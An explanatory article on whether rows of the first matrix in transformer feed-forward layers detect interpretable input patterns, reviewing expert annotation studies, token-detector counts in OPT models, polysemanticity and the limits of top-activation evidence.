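# Evidence that the first-layer rows of transformer feed-forward layers detect interpretable input patterns

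## What a first-layer row is and what it means for it to detect a pattern

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, which continue a text one piece at a time. In the standard design, feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters. Each of these layers passes a vector (a list of numbers) through two weight matrices, with a simple non-linear step in between. Researchers have proposed that each row of the first matrix acts as a pattern detector, responding to some kind of text that a person can describe.

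Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) presented the best-known version of this proposal in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They looked up the passages that most strongly activated each of 160 rows in one model, and graduate students found recurring wording or a recurring topic in the passages for every row. The paper was published in 2021, and researchers still use its terms. Whether such findings justify calling a row a "detector" depends on what the word means, and some meanings require far more evidence than others.

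A "first-layer row" is a row of the first of the two matrices inside a feed-forward layer. Every block of the model has a feed-forward layer, so these rows are found throughout the model, not only in its first block.

### What reaches the layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

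Two kinds of layer take turns adding to the stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block as two additions, which in simplified notation are

x_mid = x_pre + Attention(x_pre and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + FF(x_mid)

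Attention runs before the feed-forward layer in each block, so a row can respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one. In the sentence "I love dogs", the feed-forward layer at "dogs" reads only the vector at that position, but attention in this block and every block below it has already mixed in information from "I" and "love". Geva and colleagues therefore treat each input as standing for a prefix, the text from the start of the sentence up to a given token. "I love dogs" gives the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". One row in their examples responds to prefixes that describe a period of time and end in "a", where "while" would be a natural next word. The embedding of "a" is the same in every prefix, so distinguishing these prefixes from others ending in "a" requires information from earlier tokens.

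How much information about the prefix the vector retains varies with the architecture and has to be measured. Dunefsky and colleagues note that in Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block run in parallel on the same input. The rows in Pythia's first block can therefore respond only to the current token.

### The arithmetic of one layer

With bias terms left out, the feed-forward layer is

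FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the input vector, with d entries. K and V are the two weight matrices, each with d_m rows of d entries, and f is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. In early transformers f was usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying x by Kᵀ amounts to taking the dot product of x with every row of K: multiply the matching entries and add them up. If kᵢ is the i-th row of K and vᵢ the i-th row of V, the formula becomes a sum:

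FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

The row kᵢ, also called a key, determines how strongly the i-th hidden unit responds. This response is the unit's activation, mᵢ, which Geva and colleagues call its memory coefficient. The unit contributes its output vector vᵢ, also called a value, multiplied by mᵢ. A neuron is the row and the output vector together, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also defines it. The two are matched only by their shared position i, so shuffling the rows of K and V in the same way doesn't change the layer's behaviour, but shuffling V alone does.

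For example, suppose the input is x = (2, 1, 3) and the layer has two rows, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1), with corresponding output vectors v₁ and v₂. The dot products are 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 and 0 + 2 − 3 = −1. ReLU keeps the 5 and sets the −1 to zero, so the layer outputs 5v₁. If the middle entry of x changes from 1 to 4, the second dot product rises to 5, while the first stays at 5 because the first row has a zero in that position. The output becomes 5v₁ + 5v₂.

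Real layers are much larger. The model Geva and colleagues studied has d = 1,024 and 4,096 rows in each of its 16 feed-forward layers, or 65,536 rows in all. A typical prefix activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the layer's output sums the contributions of hundreds of neurons.

A dot product is large when the input vector is long and points in roughly the same direction as the row, so a ReLU neuron responds to a single direction in the space of possible inputs. That direction may not correspond to anything a person could name. Even a vector of random numbers has some inputs with which its dot product is highest.

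### The comparison with a memory

The letters K and V come from a comparison with key-value memories, which store pairs of vectors. Given an input, such a memory takes its dot product with every key, converts the results into weights with softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total, so that the weights add up to one) and returns the weighted average of the values. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer becomes a key-value memory if its ReLU is replaced with softmax and its biases are dropped. They then built models that replaced the feed-forward layers with fixed key and value vectors inside the attention layers, with no loss of performance. Without softmax, the activations in an ordinary feed-forward layer don't have to add up to one, so one neuron's activation can grow without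 reducing another's. On the first toy input, softmax would give weights of about 0.998 and 0.002, whereas ReLU gives 5 and 0, and doubling x would double the 5. The comparison with key-value memories holds for any weights, trained or random, so it cannot show that the keys contain anything interpretable. Geva and colleagues further conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the prefix and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

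### Gated layers

Most recent open models use a different feed-forward layer, with a gate. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the design to work from 2017 and 2020 and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. The most widely adopted variant, according to *Prox* (2026), is SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron has two rows on the input side, a gate row g and a linear row k, and its activation is

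m = Swish(x·g) × (x·k)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to its input for large positive numbers, slightly below zero for moderately negative ones, and close to zero for very negative ones. Suppose the two toy rows belong to one neuron, with (1, 0, 1) as the gate row and (0, 2, −1) as the linear row. For x = (2, 1, 3), the dot products are again 5 and −1. Swish(5) is about 4.97, so the activation is about 4.97 × −1 = −4.97. The layer therefore subtracts about 4.97 times the neuron's output vector, which a ReLU neuron cannot do because its activation is never negative.

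Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated neuron can have strong activations of either sign. This complicates the search for top inputs, because each neuron has two sets of them, the most positive and the most negative, which may have nothing in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ("MLP" is another name for the feed-forward layer), therefore count each gated neuron as two detectors. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to the product (x·g)(x·k), which equals ¼[(x·(k+g))² − (x·(k−g))²]. Strong positive activations therefore depend on the sum of the two rows, and strong negative ones on their difference. In the toy case, the formula gives ¼(16 − 36) = −5, very near the true value.

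Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, simplify the input side by analysing only the gate row, on the grounds that the gate's value is mostly positive. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, still use the older layer's terms and describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories, with a "reader" that determines when a unit responds and a "writer" that determines what it adds.

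### Substitutes for neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Hoping to find units that are easier to interpret, researchers train additional networks on the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct one such vector as a weighted sum of a few active "features" from a large set. A transcoder also has a large set of features with few active at once, but it is trained to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has one vector that sets its activation and another that it adds to the output, so the two are easy to compare. However, neurons are part of the model, while features are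 approximations fitted to it afterwards.

### Four meanings of "detects"

The sentence "this neuron detects pattern P" can stand for any of the following claims:

1. The inputs that activate the neuron most strongly share P.
2. The neuron responds to all inputs with P.
3. The neuron responds to nothing else.
4. The model uses the response.

An easy way to check whether the strongest inputs share a pattern is to run the model over a corpus, sort the prefixes by activation and read the top of the list. But the top of the list may not be typical. Bricken and colleagues studied a sparse-autoencoder feature for Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic accounted for 98% of the tokens at the feature's highest activations, 81% of all the tokens that activated it, and 25% of those that barely activated it. This is a very strong association, and they had picked the feature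 because it was easy to analyse, but someone who read only the top examples would still have thought the feature more specific to Arabic than it was.

Top examples also don't show what a neuron misses. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as detecting "years 2000 and 2001". All the inputs that activate it most strongly fit the description. A random sample of text probably wouldn't expose the error either, because "2001" is too rare to be likely to appear in it. To catch the error, one has to collect texts that match the description and check whether the neuron activates on them.

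Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether sparse-autoencoder features of the model Gemma 2 2B respond to new texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they showed a language model texts that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found the texts that failed to activate a feature nearly as close a match as real activating examples, so poorly matched texts do not explain the failures. The proportion may be higher in general, since the test left out rare features and those that needed a long context. The results are not direct evidence about neurons.

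Responding to every instance of a pattern and responding to nothing else are separate requirements, and a poorly chosen description can meet one but not the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations (2025)* gives the example of a vision neuron that activates on pictures of pets, in this case two dogs and a cat. "Dog" is too narrow a description because the neuron responds to every dog but also to the cat, while "animal" is too broad because the neuron responds only to animals but misses those that aren't pets. Only "pet" meets both requirements. Bricken and colleagues call the two properties sensitivity and specificity. Other researchers use the terms precision and recall, but which term refers to which property depends on whether they treat the neuron as a predictor of the pattern or the description as a predictor of the neuron's activation.

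A neuron can both miss examples of the pattern it is said to detect and respond to unrelated text. Huang and colleagues looked at a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the machine-written description "days of the week". It was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. They counted any activation above zero as a response. A higher threshold would remove some of the unrelated responses but add more misses, so a figure for either kind of error means little without the threshold used.

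A neuron could meet both demands and still have no effect on what the model does, because its output vector might be very short or later layers might cancel its contribution. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses, and they test for use by intervening. Suppose a neuron is thought to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". A researcher records the neuron's activation on the same prompt with a different year, say 2000, and substitutes it for the original activation while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron alone carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. In a simpler intervention, Bricken and colleagues subtracted their Arabic feature from the layer's activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

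A positive result from such an intervention is strong evidence that the model uses the neuron. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may spread the same information over many neurons, in which case changing one of them would not change the answer.

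## What experts found in the prefixes that most activate each row

Geva and colleagues tested the first of these claims, that the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron share a pattern. Their result was positive, but its strength as evidence depends on what they counted as a pattern and how often such patterns would occur by chance.

### The model and its training text

The model was a 16-block transformer that Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. It has 247 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and uses the older, ungated kind of feed-forward layer, with ReLU. It set a record on this corpus by reaching a perplexity of 18.7, down from the previous best of 29.2. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, so lower is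 better.)

The model's vocabulary has about 260,000 tokens, all whole words. If a row responds to one particular last token, a reader can therefore easily spot the word that triggers it. Most current models split rarer words into pieces, so a prefix may end in a fragment that occurs in many unrelated words.

Baevski and Auli trained the model on blocks of 3,072 consecutive tokens, so for most words it could use many earlier sentences. Geva and colleagues split the text into sentences, which simplified annotation, and started every prefix at the beginning of its sentence. Their rankings therefore show which sentence openings activate a row most when nothing comes before them. The same words in the middle of an article might activate the row more or less strongly, because attention would add information from earlier sentences.

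### The annotation procedure

Geva and colleagues picked ten rows at random from each of the model's 16 feed-forward layers. For each of these 160 rows, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. This produced about 100 million activations per row, one for the prefix ending at each token, and they kept the 25 highest. They used the training text because they assumed that any pattern stored in a row was learned from it.

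An expert, a graduate student in natural language processing, then read the 25 prefixes and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The expert described each pattern, classified it as "shallow" (recurring wording, such as the same sequence of words) or "semantic" (a recurring topic), and marked which prefixes contained it. A prefix could contain several patterns or none. Across all the rows, the experts read 4,000 prefixes.

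Unlike the preprint of December 2020, the version published in November 2021 specifies that one expert annotated each row. It also adds a reason for the threshold. A pattern in three prefixes strongly indicates a connection to the row, because this would be unlikely in sentences drawn at random. Neither version gives the number of experts or any measure of agreement between experts on the same row. Neither states whether the experts knew which layer a row came from, which could have influenced their choice between "shallow" and "semantic".

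### Patterns in every row, and a change around layer 10

The experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per row, or roughly 580 in total. On average, 65% to 80% of a row's 25 prefixes, or 16 to 20, contained at least one of the patterns recorded for that row.

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes came from similar contexts but shared no obvious wording. Geva and colleagues noted that this agreed with earlier research on other language models. They then tested the finding without human labelling by deleting words from the prefixes.

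They printed examples from five rows:

| Row | Expert's description | Label | One of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, row 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes |
| Layer 6, row 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base |
| Layer 10, row 2997 | A "part of" relation | Semantic | He was also a part of the Indian delegation |
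| Layer 13, row 2989 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until |
| Layer 16, row 1935 | TV shows | Semantic | From the original NBC daytime version, archived |

The first row is a clear case of a shallow pattern. The prefix in the table is about a sports team's bench, while another with the same word is about equipment or people "used as substitutes" in German service. In the layer 6 row, all three printed prefixes end in "base" or "bases" and are about armed forces, so the pattern includes both the word and the subject.

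The semantic examples are more mixed. "TV shows" is a topic, though two of its three prefixes contain the word "episode". The "part of" row responds to a relation, which its prefixes express in different ways: "one of the team", "a part of the Indian delegation", "among the top ten". The time-range row responds to an unfinished construction, and all three of its printed prefixes contain "am" or "pm". Another expert might have called some of these patterns shallow, or both shallow and semantic. A good deal of such disagreement could leave the general shift from wording to meaning intact, but it would cast doubt on the exact layer at which semantic patterns become more common.

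### The "press" row in full

Geva and colleagues give all 25 prefixes for only one row, row 895 of layer 5. Its expert recorded two patterns, a shallow one ("ends with the word 'press'") and a semantic one ("press/news related"). The labels break down as follows:

| Labels | Prefixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "press" | 18 | The player is able to press |
| Ends with "press" and press/news related | 3 | Groening told the press |
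| Press/news related | 1 | Hard to go back to the game after that news |
| None | 3 | Leto switched |

The shallow pattern is hard to dispute because 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press". The word is a verb in ten of these, including the example about the player, who is presumably about to press a button, and "She decides not to press", where the next word is probably "charges". In the other eleven it is a noun. Ten of the nouns refer to the news media or to what looks like a press conference, and the last is a wrestling move, the "Gorilla press". Both meanings are common among the row's strongest inputs, even though the row is in layer 5, where five rounds of attention could already have added enough context to tell a button from a newspaper.

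The expert applied the semantic label unevenly. "Groening told the press" has it, but "At post-game press" and a prefix in which a games company's staff "told gaming press" something do not. Five more prefixes that seem to use "press" in its news sense also lack the label. Adding it to all seven would raise the number of prefixes with the semantic label from 4 to 11. The number with at least one label would stay at 22, because the seven already had the shallow label, but the share with only a shallow label would fall from 72% to 44%. The comparison between layers uses shares of this kind, averaged over ten rows.

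A second expert might also have seen a games pattern, since 11 of the 25 prefixes contain "game", "games", "gaming", "player" or "players", and a pattern needs only three. That pattern would have included "Space Gun was well received by the video game", one of the three prefixes without a label, where the next word may well have been "press". The other two unlabelled prefixes both end in "switched", but two are too few for a pattern. Two of the "press" prefixes, "She decides not to press" and "she decides not to press", differ only in capitalization, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated sentences would be.

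Row 895 has fewer patterns than the average row (two versus 3.6), and a larger share of its prefixes have a label (88%, versus 65% to 80% across the sample).

### How easily chance could produce a pattern

Three prefixes in 25 is a low threshold, and common patterns are more likely to reach it by chance. If one prefix in 10,000 ends in "press", the probability that at least three of 25 random prefixes do so is about two in a billion, so Geva and colleagues are right that a specific, uncommon word would hardly ever reach the threshold by chance. But if one prefix in 20 ends in "the", 13% of random sets of 25 would contain at least three that do. If one sentence in ten is about sport, 46% of random sets would contain at least three sentences about sport. An expert who is free to choose any topic also has many chances to find one that recurs.

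The averages suggest that many of the recorded patterns were not far above the threshold. With 16 to 20 labeled prefixes and 3.6 patterns per row, the average pattern covers only four to six prefixes, or more if some prefixes have more than one label. Where one pattern covers most of the prefixes, as in row 895, the others are likely to be small. The finding that every row has at least one pattern does not distinguish between the 21 "press" prefixes and a topic that appears three times.

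The study did not include a simple control, such as mixing in some sets of 25 random prefixes without telling the experts and counting the patterns they reported in those sets. A stricter control would use the top prefixes for a random vector instead of a row, because prefixes that have a high dot product with the same vector may resemble one another even if the vector has no function in the model.

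In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had graduate students annotate output vectors from the same model. They did include random vectors, and the students found some patterns in those too. For each vector, the students read a list of 30 tokens and looked for patterns that occurred in at least four. This took 8.5 minutes per vector on average, and the researchers thought the students had missed some patterns that required specialised knowledge, such as which European villages lie near rivers. The experts in the 2021 study could likewise have found spurious patterns or missed real ones, although a prefix gives an expert more context than a single token does.

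Asking the experts to find patterns may also have affected what they found. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues gave an annotator ten texts per neuron from a newer model and an explicit "uninterpretable" option, which the annotator chose for 36 of 50 neurons. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) reports a similar check, with a different threshold, on a memory layer that researchers had added to a model for answering questions. For 78 of 100 keys, they found a semantic pattern in at least two of the five questions that most activated the key. The threshold and the wording of the task can't explain the whole difference from 2021 in either case, because the models and texts also differed.

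Geva and colleagues chose the 160 rows at random, so the sample is informative about the whole model even though it contains only 0.24% of the model's 65,536 rows. If more than about 2% of all the rows had no pattern that these experts could find, a sample of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of including one. The evidence for any single layer is weaker, because it comes from only ten rows. Even if a quarter of the rows in a layer had no pattern, there would be about a 6% chance that ten random rows all had one.

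### Why a shared pattern is not yet a detector

Since a typical prefix activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, an average row is active on roughly 10 to 50 million of the 100 million prefixes in the training text. The experts read 25 of these for each row, so their annotations don't show how the row responds to other texts with the same pattern.

The 25 prefixes listed for the "press" row are the ones that activate it most in the whole corpus, and four of them, including "Leto switched", do not end in "press". Any prefix that ends in "press" but is not on the list therefore activates the row no more strongly than those four. A word as common as "press" surely occurs far more than 21 times in 100 million words of Wikipedia, so "Leto switched" activates the row at least as strongly as almost every occurrence of "press" does.

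No threshold would therefore make this row a clean detector of "press". A threshold high enough to exclude the four other prefixes would include at most 21 occurrences of the word and miss the rest. A lower one would include "Leto switched" and possibly much other text. The row is clearly connected to the word, since 21 appearances in the top 25 could not be a coincidence. But something else must separate those 21 prefixes from all the others that end with "press", perhaps the context or some property of the input vector that has no simple description.

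The same argument applies to any row whose strongest prefixes include some without the pattern, if the pattern is common in the corpus. This probably covers many of the 160 rows, since 20% to 35% of the prefixes had no label. The argument does not apply to very rare patterns, because a row might respond strongly to every instance of such a pattern and still have other text among its top 25 prefixes.

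*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists this gap between what the strongest inputs share and what reliably activates a neuron as a common reason explanations fail. Measuring the gap for row 895 would require comparing its activations on all prefixes that end in "press" with its activations on other prefixes. Geva and colleagues looked for patterns in the prefixes that most activated a row, which is a good way to generate a hypothesis about the row but doesn't test that hypothesis.

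Reading further down the ranking can also reveal a different pattern. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in a vision model that activated most strongly for images related to snow, but also responded to dogs at lower activations. Methods that used just the highest-activating images described only the snow.

### Several patterns in one row

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern or a set of patterns, which allows for polysemantic rows. But the average of 3.6 patterns per row is weak evidence that most rows are polysemantic, because the patterns an expert records for a row can be closely related. In row 895, "press/news related" is largely one of the meanings of the word in the other pattern. In the layer 6 row, the expert treated "military" and "ends with 'base'" as a single pattern, which someone else could have recorded as two.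 Some of the smaller patterns may also be coincidences. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how many unrelated things a row responds to, and it could be too high.

It could also be too low, because it covers only the strongest inputs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) shows how large this effect can be in vision models. Earlier researchers had looked at the highest activations and judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic. In the 2023 study, 128 neurons were inspected over the full range of activations, and about 85% were judged polysemantic. Some increase was inevitable, because a neuron now counted as having a single meaning only if it responded to related concepts in every part of the range. In language models, Huang and colleagues found that when a neuron activated on text outside its description, the text mostly had no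 clear relationship to the description.

One way to deal with this is to allow more than one description per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method in which language models propose explanations for a neuron's strongest examples, break them into simpler parts and group the parts by meaning. The method then writes an explanation for each group and revises it according to how well it fits the neuron's activations. Applied to the rows from 2021, which had an average of 3.6 patterns each, this would produce a separate hypothesis for each pattern that could be tested on its own.

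Separate descriptions make a neuron easier to understand, but they don't change its output. Row 895 multiplies the same output vector by a positive number whether a prefix ends in "press" or "switched". Later layers would need information from other neurons, or from the rest of the residual stream, to distinguish the two endings.

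## Tests of the shift from wording to meaning across layers

The 2021 study found a shift from shallow to semantic patterns around layer 10, but this finding depends on how the experts distinguished wording from meaning. Researchers have also looked for the shift in the activations themselves by editing the text, counting everything that activates a neuron, and comparing the same word in different senses. Most of these tests confirm that many neurons in the lower layers respond to particular words, but the evidence about upper layers is more mixed.

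### Removing a word from the prefix

Geva and colleagues ran the first such test. They randomly picked 100 rows from each layer of their model, 1,600 in total, and took the 50 prefixes that activated each row most. They removed the first, last or a random token from each prefix and measured the relative change in the row's activation. Removing the last token changed the activation most, but this effect was smaller in upper layers. They saw this as support for their conclusion that upper rows depend less on shallow patterns.

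The test reads the activation at the end of the prefix, so removing the last token both deletes a word and moves the reading to the previous token. Cutting "dogs" from "I love dogs" moves the reading from "dogs" to "love". The row then receives a vector that started as the embedding of a different word, at a point where the model is predicting a different next word. Cutting "I" leaves the reading at "dogs". Removing the last token would therefore change the activation more than removing any other token for almost any row, whatever the row responds to.

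The change across layers is harder to dismiss, because removing the last token changes the activation in every layer. But a small effect shows only that a row doesn't depend much on the last token. A row that responds to the word "episode" anywhere in a sentence depends entirely on wording, yet it could hardly react when the last word is removed. A row that responds to meaning could also react strongly. One prefix for the layer 13 row that responds to time ranges is "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until". Without "until", a closing time is no longer the expected continuation, so the activation might fall sharply even though the expert called the pattern semantic.

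Removing a random token doesn't show whether a row responds to wording or meaning. In a 20-token prefix, a random cut has only a 5% chance of removing the one word that a row depends on, so the average change would be small even for a row that depends on a single word. The size of any single drop is also hard to interpret, because these prefixes had the highest activations out of about 100 million and almost any edit would lower them. A cleaner test would still measure the activation at the end of the prefix, but replace the last word, once with a synonym and once with an unrelated word.

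Geva and colleagues found another hint of a change in the middle of the model. They counted the neurons with a positive activation in each layer on 4,000 random prefixes from the validation text. The number drops towards layer 10, where the experts' labels switch. They note the coincidence but don't explain it. Two curves for a single model can easily turn at the same layer by chance, and a one-way change from wording to meaning would more naturally accompany a steady rise or fall than a dip. In a later family of models, the layers with the fewest active neurons are in the lower half.

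### Token detectors in the OPT models

OPT is a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which OPT neurons were active at each of more than 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, computer code and other text. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. The researchers counted weak activations the same as strong ones, which avoids the main weakness of a list of top prefixes.

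They defined a token detector by three conditions:

1. At most five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Each token that counts as detected activates the neuron at least 95% of the times it occurs.
3. The detected tokens together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

A neuron that meets these conditions responds to nearly every instance of its pattern and to almost nothing else. This standard is far stricter than requiring a pattern to appear in three of 25 prefixes. The researchers made one exception, for the special token that marks the start of a text, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

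Most of the 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles", or "he", "him" and "himself". Each layer detects at most about 1,500 tokens, but these are mostly tokens that the layers below it do not detect, so the layers together detect more than 10,000, or about a fifth of the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues compare this division of tokens among layers to an ensemble.

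Still, token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons (64 layers with 36,864 neurons each). A random sample of 160 rows, the number annotated in 2021, would have a 70% chance of containing none. These detectors show that a row can meet a demanding definition of a detector, but they provide little evidence about a typical row.

Voita and colleagues looked for the detectors in the lower half of each model. In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rises and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer on. They did not present a matching search of the upper half, so the contrast between the halves is partly inferred from how often neurons are active. Neurons are active least often in some of the lower layers, and a neuron that is active more often is less likely to depend on just a few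 tokens.

Evidence from other models supports the lower-layer result. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies, meaning a neuron active on the same inputs. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word and appeared mostly in the first two layers. Neurons that responded to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. The pattern may not extend to other architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar count for Mamba, a type of language model that works without attention. In larger Mamba models, units that detect single tokens accumulated more in the middle layers.

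Voita and colleagues also counted how many bigrams and trigrams (sequences of two and three tokens) were needed to account for 95% of a neuron's activations. As with single tokens, larger models had more specialized neurons. They also looked for trigram detectors, which could respond to up to 50 trigrams but otherwise had to meet the same 95% conditions. The detectors in each layer again covered mostly new trigrams, and the number covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. Some of these neurons may instead detect one rare token. A token that occurs 30 times in the data can end at most 30 different trigrams, so its detector could be counted as a trigram detector.

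### Neurons that never activate

Many neurons in the lower half of the OPT models were "dead", meaning they were never active, even on a collection of more than 20 million tokens. Over 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of the largest model, while the upper half of the models had no dead neurons. Prefixes can't be ranked by activation for a dead neuron, because they all tie at zero.

Voita and colleagues suggest that this contrast reflects the shift from wording to meaning. In their account, a large model has enough neurons to dedicate one to each of many shallow patterns, with some left over, but meanings are so numerous that upper-layer neurons have to be shared among them. The explanation is plausible, but dead neurons don't test it, since nobody knows what they would respond to.

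Neurons that are inactive for 20 million tokens may not be dead. Such a neuron could still respond about once in every 7 million tokens, and so could have been active some 27,000 times over the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training text. Voita and colleagues accept that some of these neurons may detect very rare patterns, and argue that this would fit their explanation just as well.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters doesn't fit this pattern. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialize in a few tokens. It applies layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models apply it before. The contrast between lower and upper layers therefore depends on design choices as well as on the nature of language. The 2021 model normalizes before the feed-forward layer, as most of the OPT models do.

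### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons in the OPT models respond to where a token is in the text, regardless of what the text says. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the position, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I = (1/T) · Σ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

Here fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is how often it is active overall, and the sum runs over all T = 2,048 positions. If the neuron is equally active everywhere, then fₚ = f and every logarithm is zero, so I is zero. If it is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second, I is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers called a neuron positional if I was above 0.05. This threshold is low, because a neuron active at a third of the positions in one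 half and two-thirds in the other would score about 0.057.

Many of the neurons they found have a much clearer pattern than that. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active only in certain ranges of positions. Together they cover the whole text, and none of the ten is redundant. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such finely tuned neurons. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as being active only before a certain position. The researchers found positional neurons even in a model they trained without any information about position. Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure on GPT-2 in 2024 and found positional neurons concentrated in its first three layers.

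Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons do not fit the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. The arithmetic of that view still applies to them, but its conjecture about what rows and output vectors contain does not. The activation of a strongly positional neuron does not depend on the text, and its output vector does not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. The labels used in 2021, which describe shared wording or a shared topic, would not suit such a neuron either. If it were active only near the start of a text, the pattern in its top prefixes would be that they are all very short.

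### Output vectors that oppose their own trigger

A vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output vector by the output embedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers had mostly looked at the highest scores. Voita and colleagues also looked at the lowest and found that token detectors tend to suppress the token that activates them. For example, the output vector of a neuron that detects "weather" favours "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and has some of its lowest scores for "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors have an output vector that points away from the tokens they detect.

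The researchers conclude that the model actively removes information about the current word from the residual stream. This could explain the shift across layers, because upper rows would have less wording left to respond to. Lowering the score for "weather" right after "weather" also improves the prediction, since words rarely follow themselves. The projection alone can't show which of the two effects matters in the model. Gerstner and Schütze describe the same neurons as suppressing repetition.

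Gerstner and Schütze also question whether the finding applies to newer, gated models. They compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In early and middle layers, the output vector tended to point in a similar direction to the linear row, so these neurons mostly reinforce what they respond to. In the last layers, more output vectors pointed the opposite way. The comparison uses only the weights, so it does not identify which neurons are token detectors, but it gives no sign that the lower layers of these models mainly remove their input.

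### Word combinations spread over many neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the lower layers respond to combinations of words in a much less tidy way than the one neuron per word that the token detectors suggest. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". To count, a neuron had to respond to the whole term but not to other pairs that shared one of its words, such as "social media" or "national security".

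For every term, many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", among other things. But in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have mistaken it for a detector of a German word fragment.

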